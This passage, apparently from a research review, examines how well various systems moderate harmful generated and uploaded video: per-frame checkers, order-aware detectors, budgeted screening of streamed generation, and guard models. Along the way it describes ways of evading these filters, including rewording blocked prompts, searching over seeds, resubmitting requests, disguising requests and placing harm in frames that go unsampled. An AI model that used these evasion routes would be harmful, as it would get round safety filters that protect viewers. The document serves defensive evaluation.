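Checking every frame takes about 12 times as much work as checking eight, and it would have caught only a third of these clips. The second group, in which Q16 flagged no frames, isn't entirely free of visible harm. When the team showed 29 saved clips of this kind to Qwen2.5-VL one frame at a time, the model flagged 24 percent of them.

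The 32.7 percent also depends on the threshold, which the team set at 0.45 using just 30 harmless clips. A different 30 could have put the threshold anywhere between 0.28 and 0.88, and the success rate would have been between 27 and 62 percent. On four other open generators, the rate was 29 to 46 percent. All of these rates come from prompts that asked for this kind of harm, so they don't show how common it is among generated or uploaded videos.

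### What people saw

An automated judge might flag clips that people would consider harmless, so the team recruited 110 people online to rate 61 of the clips that had passed the checker and 64 harmless controls. Each group of 22 saw the material in only one form. A rating above 50 out of 100 counted as a decision to block.

| What participants saw | Harmful clips blocked | Harmless controls blocked |
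|---|---|---|
| Video in order | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| Eight still frames in order | 59.8% | 4.6% |
| Shuffled video | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| Reversed video | 12.9% | 5.0% |
| One frame | 9.8% | 4.6% |

Shuffling makes a video jerky and hard to follow, which could by itself have made people less likely to notice harm. Reversing a video keeps the motion smooth, yet people blocked even fewer of the reversed clips.

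People also recognised most of the harm from the same eight still frames that the checker had already inspected, so for these short clips a moderator might be able to detect the harm by reading those frames together, without needing more.

The 70.6 percent figure covers more than harm that depends on order, because 32 of the 61 clips contained a frame that Q16 would have flagged if it had inspected it. Participants who saw a single frame from one of the other 29 clips blocked it 5.4 percent of the time, about the same rate as for single frames from the controls. The instructions also named the kind of harm to look for, which may have raised the block rates for the harmful clips.

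A majority of participants agreed with the judge on 87 percent of the clips it had called harmful. Adjusting for this lowers the 32.7 percent to 28.5 percent and the 25 percent to 21.8 percent. The judge's verdicts depended much less on frame order than people's did. It still called 54 percent of the shuffled clips harmful, while a majority of participants did so for only 11 percent.

### An order-aware detector and its AUC

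The team tested a detector that reads the frames in order as a possible remedy. They measured how well it distinguished each harmful clip from the same clip with its frames shuffled, using AUC ("area under the curve"). AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. The order-aware detector scored 0.74, compared with 0.50 for per-frame checking and 0.84 for ratings from human participants.

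An AUC of 0.74 means that the detector ranks about one pair in four in the wrong order. Suppose a filter used this detector, that it separated harmful clips from ordinary videos equally well, and that the scores of each group followed a bell curve of the same width. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the filter would catch only about 8 percent of the harmful clips. To catch 95 percent, it would have to flag about 77 percent of the harmless videos. If one video in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than 1 percent of the flags at the 1 percent false alarm rate would be correct.

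Performance on ordinary videos could be better or worse, because a moderator doesn't normally have to tell a video from a copy with its frames shuffled. The team didn't measure the false alarm rate on ordinary footage. The test was also partly circular, since the same model had helped decide which clips counted as harmful.

The detector's AUC fell to 0.52 on clips prepared to evade it. But the harm in those clips tended to show in individual frames, where a per-frame checker can find it. Using the detector and the per-frame checker together held the attacker's success rate to about 30 percent, so they work better together than alone.

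AUC also doesn't show what kind of mistake a model makes. In *Same Clip, Different Moment*, Vasileva (2026) gave six recent models five-second windows from real footage, mostly dashcam recordings of accidents, and asked them to rate the danger. Here, AUC measures how often a model's rating rose between one second before the danger began and half a second after. People scored 0.73, and the closest models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, scored 0.68 and 0.67.

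Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi-K3.1-Pro had nearly the same AUC, 0.60 and 0.59, but Opus 5.5 warned too early and Kimi too late. One second before the danger began, Opus 5.5 warned in 57 percent of clips and people in 25 percent. Half a second before the accident, Kimi warned in only 59 percent and people in 84 percent. Vasileva didn't shuffle the frames, so some of these warnings may have depended on the last frame alone.

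### Choosing a lucky seed

*The Temporal Moderation Gap* also reports a serious error in its early results. One of its methods was an automated search that tried up to 13 versions of a prompt, made a clip from each and kept the most successful. Scored on the same seed used to choose them, the selected prompts appeared to succeed 46.7 percent of the time, compared with 11.7 percent for unmodified prompts. On four new seeds, the rates were 7.5 and 5.3 percent.

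The same prompt can produce a harmful clip with one seed and a harmless one with another, so the search had kept many prompts that succeeded once by luck. If each clip had an independent 7.5 percent chance of success, at least one of 13 tries would succeed about 64 percent of the time. This is an upper limit, because some prompts never succeed. The apparent rate of 46.7 percent is well below that limit.

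Someone who needs only one harmful clip can keep whichever attempt succeeds, so the higher figure is some indication of what a persistent user could obtain. But it isn't evidence that the search writes better prompts, since the unmodified prompts had only one try each. The team's remedy is to choose prompts on one set of seeds and score them on another. They warn that other studies of automated prompt searches may contain the same error.

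### How well video models read order

Ordinary video benchmarks reveal little about whether a model uses the order of the frames. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Index*, shuffled the frames in 51 benchmarks and found that models kept a median of 96 percent of their accuracy. The models may have ignored the order, but many of the questions probably didn't depend on it. A model can identify the colour of a car, for instance, from frames in any order.

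*TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that does depend on timing. It uses pairs of videos that look alike but show different events, such as something opening and something closing. To pass on a pair, a model must answer two questions correctly about both videos, which random guessing would achieve about 6 percent of the time. GPT-5 passed on 46.3 percent of the pairs, but on only 3 percent when the team shuffled the frames, which is good evidence that it used their order. People passed on 98.2 percent.

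Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better than GPT-5, scoring 48.2 percent at one frame per second. Its score rose to 56.2 percent at five frames per second, then fell to 49.7 percent at ten. Both models are about a year old, so newer ones may do better.

A simpler test is to tell whether a video is playing forwards or backwards. Han, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Arrow of Time*, report that people were right 89.2 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 59.9 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. To find where models lose the information, they trained classifiers on the output of different encoders. Classifiers did no better than chance when the encoders processed frames separately, but one reached 88.8 percent with V-JEPA, an encoder that processes several frames together.

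Even with a good encoder, the language model can't use the order of the frames if the connector discards it. Han and colleagues compared two ways of compressing a video to 256 tokens. Accuracy was 92 percent when the connector kept all 16 time steps but reduced the detail in each, and 78.8 percent when it merged neighbouring time steps and kept more detail. Their best model reached 98.1 percent after training on this task. An operator who adopted the first design might therefore detect movement better but miss more of the small corner pictures used in the insertion experiments.

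Sampling can also remove the evidence of which event came first. If a lamp is off and a notebook closed in one frame, and the lamp is on and the notebook open in the next, no model can tell which changed first. *EvOrderBench* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recognise such cases. Three closed models correctly declined to give an order at least 90 percent of the time, but the best open model did so 83 percent of the time. Most open models tended to guess once the frames showed that at least one of the events had happened. A moderator that guesses could report a harmful sequence, or dismiss one, without any evidence of the order.

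Such guesses often follow the usual course of events. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) tested models on short cooking videos, some with the steps rearranged or the pictures blanked out. Choosing the normal order of the steps accounted for 56 to 70 percent of the models' errors, compared with 2.6 percent for people. This could be a problem in moderation if a dangerous sequence differs from a familiar one only in the order of its steps.

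### Harm spread across scenes

Some videos convey harm by combining scenes that are harmless separately, for example to make an offensive comparison between two groups. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied generated videos of this kind in *Distributed Implicit Harm*. People found harm in 96 percent of the videos when they watched them whole, and in 2.5 percent when they saw only the separate scenes. Unlike the clip of the stove, some of these videos might still be harmful with the scenes in a different order, but a per-frame checker would miss them too, because it judges each frame separately.

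With a general moderation prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 17.9 percent of the harmful videos, GPT-5.4 11.2 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 20.7 percent. A written list of prohibited categories raised these rates to 44.3, 14.5 and 38.3 percent. A detection counted only if the model also explained the harm correctly. On 128 real videos from social media, Gemini detected 35.2 percent with the list and GPT-5.4 detected 18.8 percent.

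Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested three models with more frames, and going from 8 to 64 changed the detection rate by at most 1.7 percentage points. Training open models on examples with explanations of how the scenes combined helped far more, raising detection by the strongest ones by more than 60 percentage points without increasing false alarms. Detection also rose sharply on the real videos, which the models had not seen in training.

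## Experiments on spending a limited screening budget

A video language model that reads frames in order can detect harm that a per-frame checker misses, but running it on all footage takes a lot of compute. If an operator can run it on only a small part of the footage, the results depend heavily on which part is chosen. Several teams have tested ways of choosing that take little compute. The most detailed experiment concerns AI generators that show each piece of a video as soon as they have made it.

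### Exposure on a generated stream

Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, studied Self-Forcing, a generator that turns a written request into video one chunk at a time. Each stream lasts about five seconds and has 81 frames, divided into seven chunks. The viewer sees each chunk as soon as it is decoded, and nobody can take it back, so a moderator that waits for the finished clip decides too late, however accurate it is.

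The team judges a defence by its exposure, the number of harmful frames a viewer sees before the stream stops. If harm begins in chunk ν, the defence stops the stream at chunk τ, and chunk t contains h_t harmful frames, the exposure is

E = h_ν + h_(ν+1) + … + h_(τ−1)

Suppose harm begins in the third chunk and fills every frame from then on. Each chunk after the first has 12 frames. A moderator that stops the stream at the fifth chunk has let the third and fourth through, so the exposure is 24 frames, or 1.5 seconds. If it withholds the third chunk, the exposure is zero.

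### A score from inside the generator

The accurate test in this experiment is a video language model that classifies each decoded chunk of video as harmful or harmless. The fast test is a small network that scores the chunk before it is decoded into frames. The generator starts from random noise and refines it in four steps, and its layers produce long lists of numbers that describe the scene. The small network uses the numbers from one of the middle layers at the last step. Because the generator has already calculated them, scoring a chunk takes only 1.8 milliseconds, compared with 322 for the video language model.

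The score is too unreliable to stop streams by itself. When the team let it do so, it interrupted 4.4 percent of the harmless streams and still left an average exposure of 6.61 frames. In the full system, a high score only triggers a call to the video language model, and the stream continues if that model clears the chunk. A false alarm from the score then uses a third of a second of computing instead of interrupting the video, so the operator can set the threshold much lower.

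### A threshold calibrated on harmless streams

To set the threshold, an operator can run n harmless streams, record the highest score each one reaches, and sort these n values from lowest to highest. If the operator accepts calls on a share α of harmless streams, the threshold is the value in position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 streams and an α of 5 percent, it is the 95th value. A new harmless stream is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at most a 5 percent chance of crossing the threshold.

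The guarantee holds however the scores are distributed, but only if new harmless streams resemble the ones used for calibration. It is also an average over many possible calibrations, so a single one can miss its target. With 112 calibration streams and a target of 1 percent, 3.5 percent of new harmless streams crossed the threshold. With a target of 10 percent, 8.8 percent did.

More importantly, the guarantee covers only how often harmless streams trigger a call, not how much harm gets through. For their main comparison, Cao, Ding and colleagues instead set thresholds so that the video model examined about five frames per harmless stream on one part of the data, then measured exposure on the other part.

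### Results on 599 streams

The comparison used 374 streams from requests for harmful content and 225 from harmless requests. The harmful requests covered pornography, violence, disturbing imagery and sequences of actions whose order makes them harmful.

| Defence | Harmful frames seen, of 81 | Frames scored per harmless stream | Harmless streams interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.25 | 0 | 0% |
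| Image moderator, 1 frame per second | 14.20 | 6.0 | 0.9% |
| Image moderator, 16 frames per second | 9.36 | 80.3 | 1.3% |
| Video model on every chunk | 0.91 | 80.1 | 1.8% |
| Video model on the first chunk only | 13.40 | 9.0 | 0.4% |
| Video model on random chunks | 37.20 | 4.8 | 0.9% |
| Video model on chunks with high scores | 2.35 | 5.3 | 0.4% |

Guided calls left 1.44 more harmful frames than checking every chunk, but used a fifteenth as much of the screening budget on harmless streams. The differences in the last column mean little because they come from only one to four interrupted streams.

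Random calls did badly because harm in these streams usually continues to the end once it starts, so a check has to come early to prevent much of it. The random budget covered about 6 percent of chunks. If harm began at the start of the stream and a perfect moderator checked each chunk with that probability, the viewer would still see nearly 80 percent of the harmful frames. The measured result is close to this estimate, since 37.20 is 80 percent of 46.25.

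The image moderator was at a disadvantage because it inspected frames after the viewer had seen them. When the team held each chunk back until the moderator had finished, exposure at 16 frames per second fell from 9.36 to 7.27. The moderator was also the slower of the two detectors, taking about 2.5 seconds per chunk, so the number of frames scored is a poor guide to processing time when the models differ.

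Guided calls left fewer harmful frames as the budget grew. With a budget of about ten frames per harmless stream they left 1.49, and with 40 they left 0.91, the same as checking everything. In streams three times as long, guided calls left 8.78 of 134 harmful frames with a budget of 6.7 frames per harmless stream, while random calls left 116. Raising the budget to about 20 frames reduced the number left by guided calls to 3.76.

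The 2.35 figure probably reflects a little luck. When the team retrained the scoring network three times from different random starting points, exposure was between 3.17 and 4.36 frames. They had settled on the original network before trying the others, so they didn't pick it for its result, but they recommend using the range as the typical outcome. Exposure in that range is still about a tenth of what remained with random calls.

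The operator of this generator may not need to limit screening. The generator took 1.87 seconds to make a chunk in the timing test, so running the video model on every chunk would add about 17 percent to that time. Some companies might accept that. Screening only some chunks becomes more valuable with a larger video model or a faster generator.

Another weakness is that the team used five automatic signals to label frames as harmful, and one of them was the same video language model that served as the accurate test. To check the labels, the team asked 50 people to judge 790 chunks, each shown as six still frames. With borderline chunks counted as harmful, people agreed with 96.1 percent of the harmful labels, and the labels covered 82.8 percent of the chunks that people considered harmful. The ranking of the defences was the same under human judgments. On 70 complete streams, exposure based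 on those judgments was 48.6 frames with no defence, 39.1 with random calls, 3.1 with guided calls and 1.2 with the video model on every chunk.

### Requests that don't name the harm

The strongest defence in the experiment was a filter that checked only the written request. It isn't in the table because it doesn't examine the video. It refused 366 of the 374 harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. The other eight harmful requests produced no harmful frames, so exposure was zero. The filter took 0.04 seconds per stream. But every harmful request in this set named the content wanted, which made the requests easy to filter.

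Cao, Ding and colleagues also wrote 509 requests that never name any harm. Some describe a situation that would be unsafe to show, and others combine details that are harmless separately. The filter blocked 21.8 percent of the 509, but this isn't a detection rate, because 130 of them were ordinary requests in risky settings, such as an amateur boxing match. It blocked about 22 percent of the other 379. Only 21.2 percent of all 509 streams contained harm, so many of the requests that the filter passed led to harmless streams.

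Almost 24 percent of the ordinary requests produced harmful frames, although nothing in their wording asked for any. No request filter can catch these cases, so someone has to check the video itself.

Guided calls performed less well on these 509 streams. Average exposure was 7.91 frames with no defence, 6.18 with random calls and 3.26 with guided calls. An image moderator running at two frames per second reduced it to 2.08, but scored about twice as many frames. The team attributes the weaker result to training the scoring network on harm that people had requested, whereas harm nobody asked for is mostly visible in a single frame. Retraining the network on half of the new streams reduced exposure on the other half from 3.89 frames to about 2.7, compared with 2.03 when the video model ran on every chunk.

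The team also had the model behind the filter reword the 366 requests it had blocked, and 154 of them passed the filter within eight attempts. Rewording removed much of the harm, as the resulting streams averaged 14.93 harmful frames with no defence instead of 46.25. Guided calls reduced this average to 2.59.

Guided calls worked worst when the request changed during the stream. In 240 streams that switched to a harmful request partway through, exposure was 10.93 frames with no defence, 6.63 with guided calls and 1.48 when the video model ran on every chunk. The generator's memory holds the harmless opening for a while, so the pictures change before the score does. This is a serious weakness, because letting viewers redirect a scene as they watch is one of the main reasons to stream generated video.

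### Why uploads need another method

Only the operator of a generator can use this kind of score. An uploaded file contains the finished pictures and sound but not the numbers the generator computed while making them, and a phone recording never had such numbers. A platform could get something similar by running each upload through its own model, but this would take extra computation.

The video model's low error rate may not carry over to camera footage either. In *PaSBench-Video* (2026), Zhao, Xie and colleagues had 13 models watch 740 videos as if live and warn of approaching accidents. Models that detected more of the dangers also raised more false alarms, and those with high detection rates warned on most of the safe clips. Predicting an accident is harder than recognising pornography, but a moderator of live streams faces both kinds of task.

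### SafeLens and other video guard models

*SAFELENS* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage moderator for uploaded videos. It takes between two and 20 frames, at most one per second, and passes them through a small video language model along with a written policy. Because generating an answer one token at a time is slow, a tiny classifier instead reads the model's internal state after a single pass and estimates the probability of seven labels, six for different kinds of harm and one for safe videos. This takes 0.04 seconds.

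If the highest probability is at least 90 percent, the system keeps the verdict. Otherwise, another model describes each frame, and the video language model writes out its reasoning before it decides. This slow stage takes 5.02 seconds. The whole system averaged 1.76 seconds, which implies that about a third of the videos needed the slow stage.

The team compared SafeLens with general models and with guard models, which developers train for moderation. *SafeWatch* (2024) presents a guard model that uses a small network to split a video into events, takes one frame from each, and discards visual tokens that have little to do with the written rules. The model in *OmniGuard* (2025) covers text, images, video and sound, and outputs an explanation with each verdict. The test set contained 535 AI-generated videos averaging six seconds.

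| Model | Average accuracy over the seven labels | Harmless videos judged safe |
|---|---|---|
| SafeLens | 76.7% | 79.5% |
| SafeLens, fast stage alone | 73.1% | 87.6% |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) | 62.9% | 87.1% |
| SafeWatch | 59.5% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 90.8% |
| OmniGuard (7 billion parameters) | 47.5% | 85.3% |

SafeLens has the best average but the highest false alarm rate in the table. It flagged 20.5 percent of the harmless videos, compared with 9.2 percent for SafeWatch. If one upload in 1,000 were harmful and SafeLens flagged every one, fewer than one flag in 200 would be correct. The first column doesn't show what share of harmful videos each model missed, because flagging a violent video as "extreme" isn't counted as correct.

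SafeLens had higher accuracy and a lower false alarm rate on 1,004 real videos than on generated ones. On the real videos, its average accuracy was 83.7 percent and its false alarm rate was 9.5 percent, compared with 53.4 and 4.2 percent for SafeWatch. The SafeWatch paper reports a much higher accuracy for its own model, 72.0 percent on generated videos. According to Nahin and colleagues, SafeWatch's original tests mixed harmless examples into each category of harm, so a model also got credit for recognising safe videos.

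Gemma 4 took 9.52 seconds per video on the same hardware as SafeLens. The SafeWatch paper reports 3.9 seconds per video for its model and 6.3 for GPT-4o, but those tests used other videos. Counts of arithmetic operations are easier to compare. Even if SafeLens sent every video to its slow stage, it would need fewer operations than SafeWatch, mainly because SafeLens has a much smaller language model.

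It is uncertain whether the slow stage helps enough to justify the extra time and false alarms. It raised average accuracy on the generated videos by 3.6 percentage points, but also raised the false alarm rate from 12.4 to 20.5 percent. On a separate set of real videos, sending more cases to the slow stage increased the average time from 0.41 to 1.7 seconds, while accuracy stayed between 82.0 and 82.9 percent.

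Research on text supports the same conclusion. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained two moderation models on the same data, one of which wrote out its reasoning before each verdict. The reasoning didn't improve accuracy and took about 100 times as much computation. Na suggests that current tests may be too easy for reasoning to help.

For video, the evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. In *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a guard model that always reasons before giving a verdict. It slightly outperformed SafeWatch on a collection of violent videos, with 94 to 95 percent accuracy against 93.8. SafeWatch did better on crime videos, with 96.4 percent against 89.7, and on fake videos, with 79.8 percent against 62.4 at best. The two models also differ in their training and their choice of frames, so the comparison can't show whether reasoning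 itself helps.

### Combining several sampling rates

Another use for extra computation is to look at the same footage several times. The study of harmful teen videos on Douyin and Kwai compared ways of combining its classifier's verdicts at four sampling rates (0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1 frame per second). *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* reports these results for a test set of 350 videos, half of them harmful:

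| Rule | Part of the video | Recall | False alarm rate | Time per video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rate (0.5 frames per second) | First 10 seconds | 91.43% | 4.57% | 1.13 s |
| Majority of four rates | First 10 seconds | 91.43% | 4.57% | 5.41 s |
| Any of four rates | First 10 seconds | 96.57% | 8.00% | 5.41 s |
| Any of four rates | First 30 seconds | 94.86% | 6.29% | 8.34 s |

Flagging a video if screening at any sampling rate found harm caught nine more harmful videos than using the single rate, but it also wrongly flagged six more harmless ones and took almost five times as long. The majority rule took just as long and did no better than the single rate.

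The same study's 4.30 percent false alarm rate comes from a separate test of the deployed classifier on 1,000 newly collected videos. The any-of-four rule had a false alarm rate between 6.29 and 8.00 percent. The team had rejected that rule as too slow for large-scale use and chosen a single sampling rate on the first ten seconds.

The four verdicts were far from independent. If each pass had the error rates of the single pass and the errors were independent, the any-of-four rule would have caught nearly every harmful video and wrongly flagged 17 percent of the harmless ones. The measured changes were much smaller, which is unsurprising because every pass used the same model, title, speech transcript and on-screen text.

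The four sets of frames also overlap. If sampling starts at the beginning of the video, every frame in the 0.5 set is also in the 1.0 set. The four passes take about 25 frames from ten seconds of video, but only about 18 are different. A single pass at 2.5 frames per second, which the team didn't test, would cover 25 different frames and catch at least one from any segment longer than 0.4 seconds. But some of the gain in recall may come from asking the model again with slightly different input, which a single pass wouldn't do.

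### What the cheap stage can't pass on

These designs save money in different places, so they also miss different things.

| Design | What the cheap stage reads | What it misses or can't pass on | Test against someone who targets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided calls (Cao, Ding and colleagues) | The generator's internal state for every chunk | Harmful chunks with low scores, especially after a change of request | Repeated requests only |
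| SafeLens | Up to 20 frames, through its own model | Harm between those frames, and videos it confidently misjudges | None reported |
| SafeWatch | The whole video, to split it into events | Harm that isn't visible in the frame chosen for its event | Disguised requests, but no attack on the event splitter |
| Teen video classifier | Frames from the first ten seconds, title, speech and on-screen text | Later harm that leaves no trace in the title, speech or on-screen text | None reported |

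Both stages of SafeLens use the same frames, so the second stage cannot detect content that those frames missed. In a ten-minute video, 20 frames are about 30 seconds apart, and a two-second segment has roughly a 7 percent chance of containing one. The tests used six-second videos, which did not expose this limit. The fast stage also makes some mistakes with high confidence, as does the small model in ByteDance's cascade. On the 644 videos that the team used to choose the threshold, the fast stage classified 67.4 percent without sending them to the slow stage, and it got 5.1 percent of those wrong, or about 22 videos.

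SafeWatch's event splitter might do better with a clip spliced into a longer video, because it should treat the cut as the start of a new event and give the clip its own frame. This is a guess, because the insertion experiments didn't include SafeWatch. The splitter wouldn't have this advantage with a small picture in the corner, which creates no cut.

The classifier for teen videos has the most obvious gap because it takes no frames after the tenth second. It can detect later harmful content only from the title, the speech transcript or on-screen text. Skipping the later frames is a reasonable shortcut for a team measuring how common harmful videos are, but a poor one for a platform whose uploaders know the rule. In the study, 23 percent of the harmful videos contained visual noise or similar tampering meant to evade detection.

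Cao, Ding and colleagues tested a user who submits the same request up to four times and keeps whichever stream passes screening. Total exposure over the attempts rose from 2.53 to 8.28 frames with guided calls, and from 0.91 to 2.34 frames when the video model ran on every chunk. The team didn't test a user who could see the score.

One of their failed experiments suggests that such a user would be a problem. They tried to remove the harm from flagged streams by pushing the generator's internal state away from the pattern linked to high harm scores. The score fell below the threshold in 88 percent of 359 attempts, but average exposure fell only from 46.25 to 40.74 frames. Most of the harmful content stayed on screen, usually with a score too low to flag it. Customers of a hosted service can't edit the internal state, but a request that happened to have the same effect would keep the video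 model from being called.

Guard models also do much worse when people disguise their aims. In *Multi2AV-Safety*, Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested eight guard models on 11,024 harmful requests to generate video with sound. Each request combined at least two of text, images, audio and video. GuardReasoner-Omni caught 86 percent of the direct requests, but 50 to 52 percent when people hid their purpose, altered the input to confuse a model, or split the harmful event into harmless-looking steps. Six other guards, including SafeWatch, can't read all four kinds of input and caught between 10 and 60 percent overall.

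Jiang and colleagues trained their own guard to recognise such disguises, and it caught 83 to 95 percent of each kind. All the requests were harmful, so the tests could not measure false alarm rates. Every guard was also tested on the same requests, and an attacker who adapted to one guard might do better.

An operator who uses guided calls could reserve a few for randomly chosen chunks. Judging by the 37.20 frames that random calls left, this would prevent little harm directly. But it would turn up harmful chunks with low scores, as a random audit of discarded frames would, and the operator could use them to retrain the scoring network.
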